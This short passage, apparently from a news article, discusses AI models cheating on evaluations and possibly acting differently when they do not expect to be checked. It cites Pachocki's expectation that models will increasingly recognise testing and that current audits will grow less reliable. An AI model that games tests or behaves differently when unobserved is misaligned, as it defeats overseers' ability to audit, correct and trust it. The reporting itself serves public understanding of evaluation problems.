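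This is less reassuring if models behave differently when they do not expect anyone to check. Pachocki, whose company's model had the lowest rate of cheating, expects that models will increasingly recognise when people are testing them and that current auditing methods will become less reliable.
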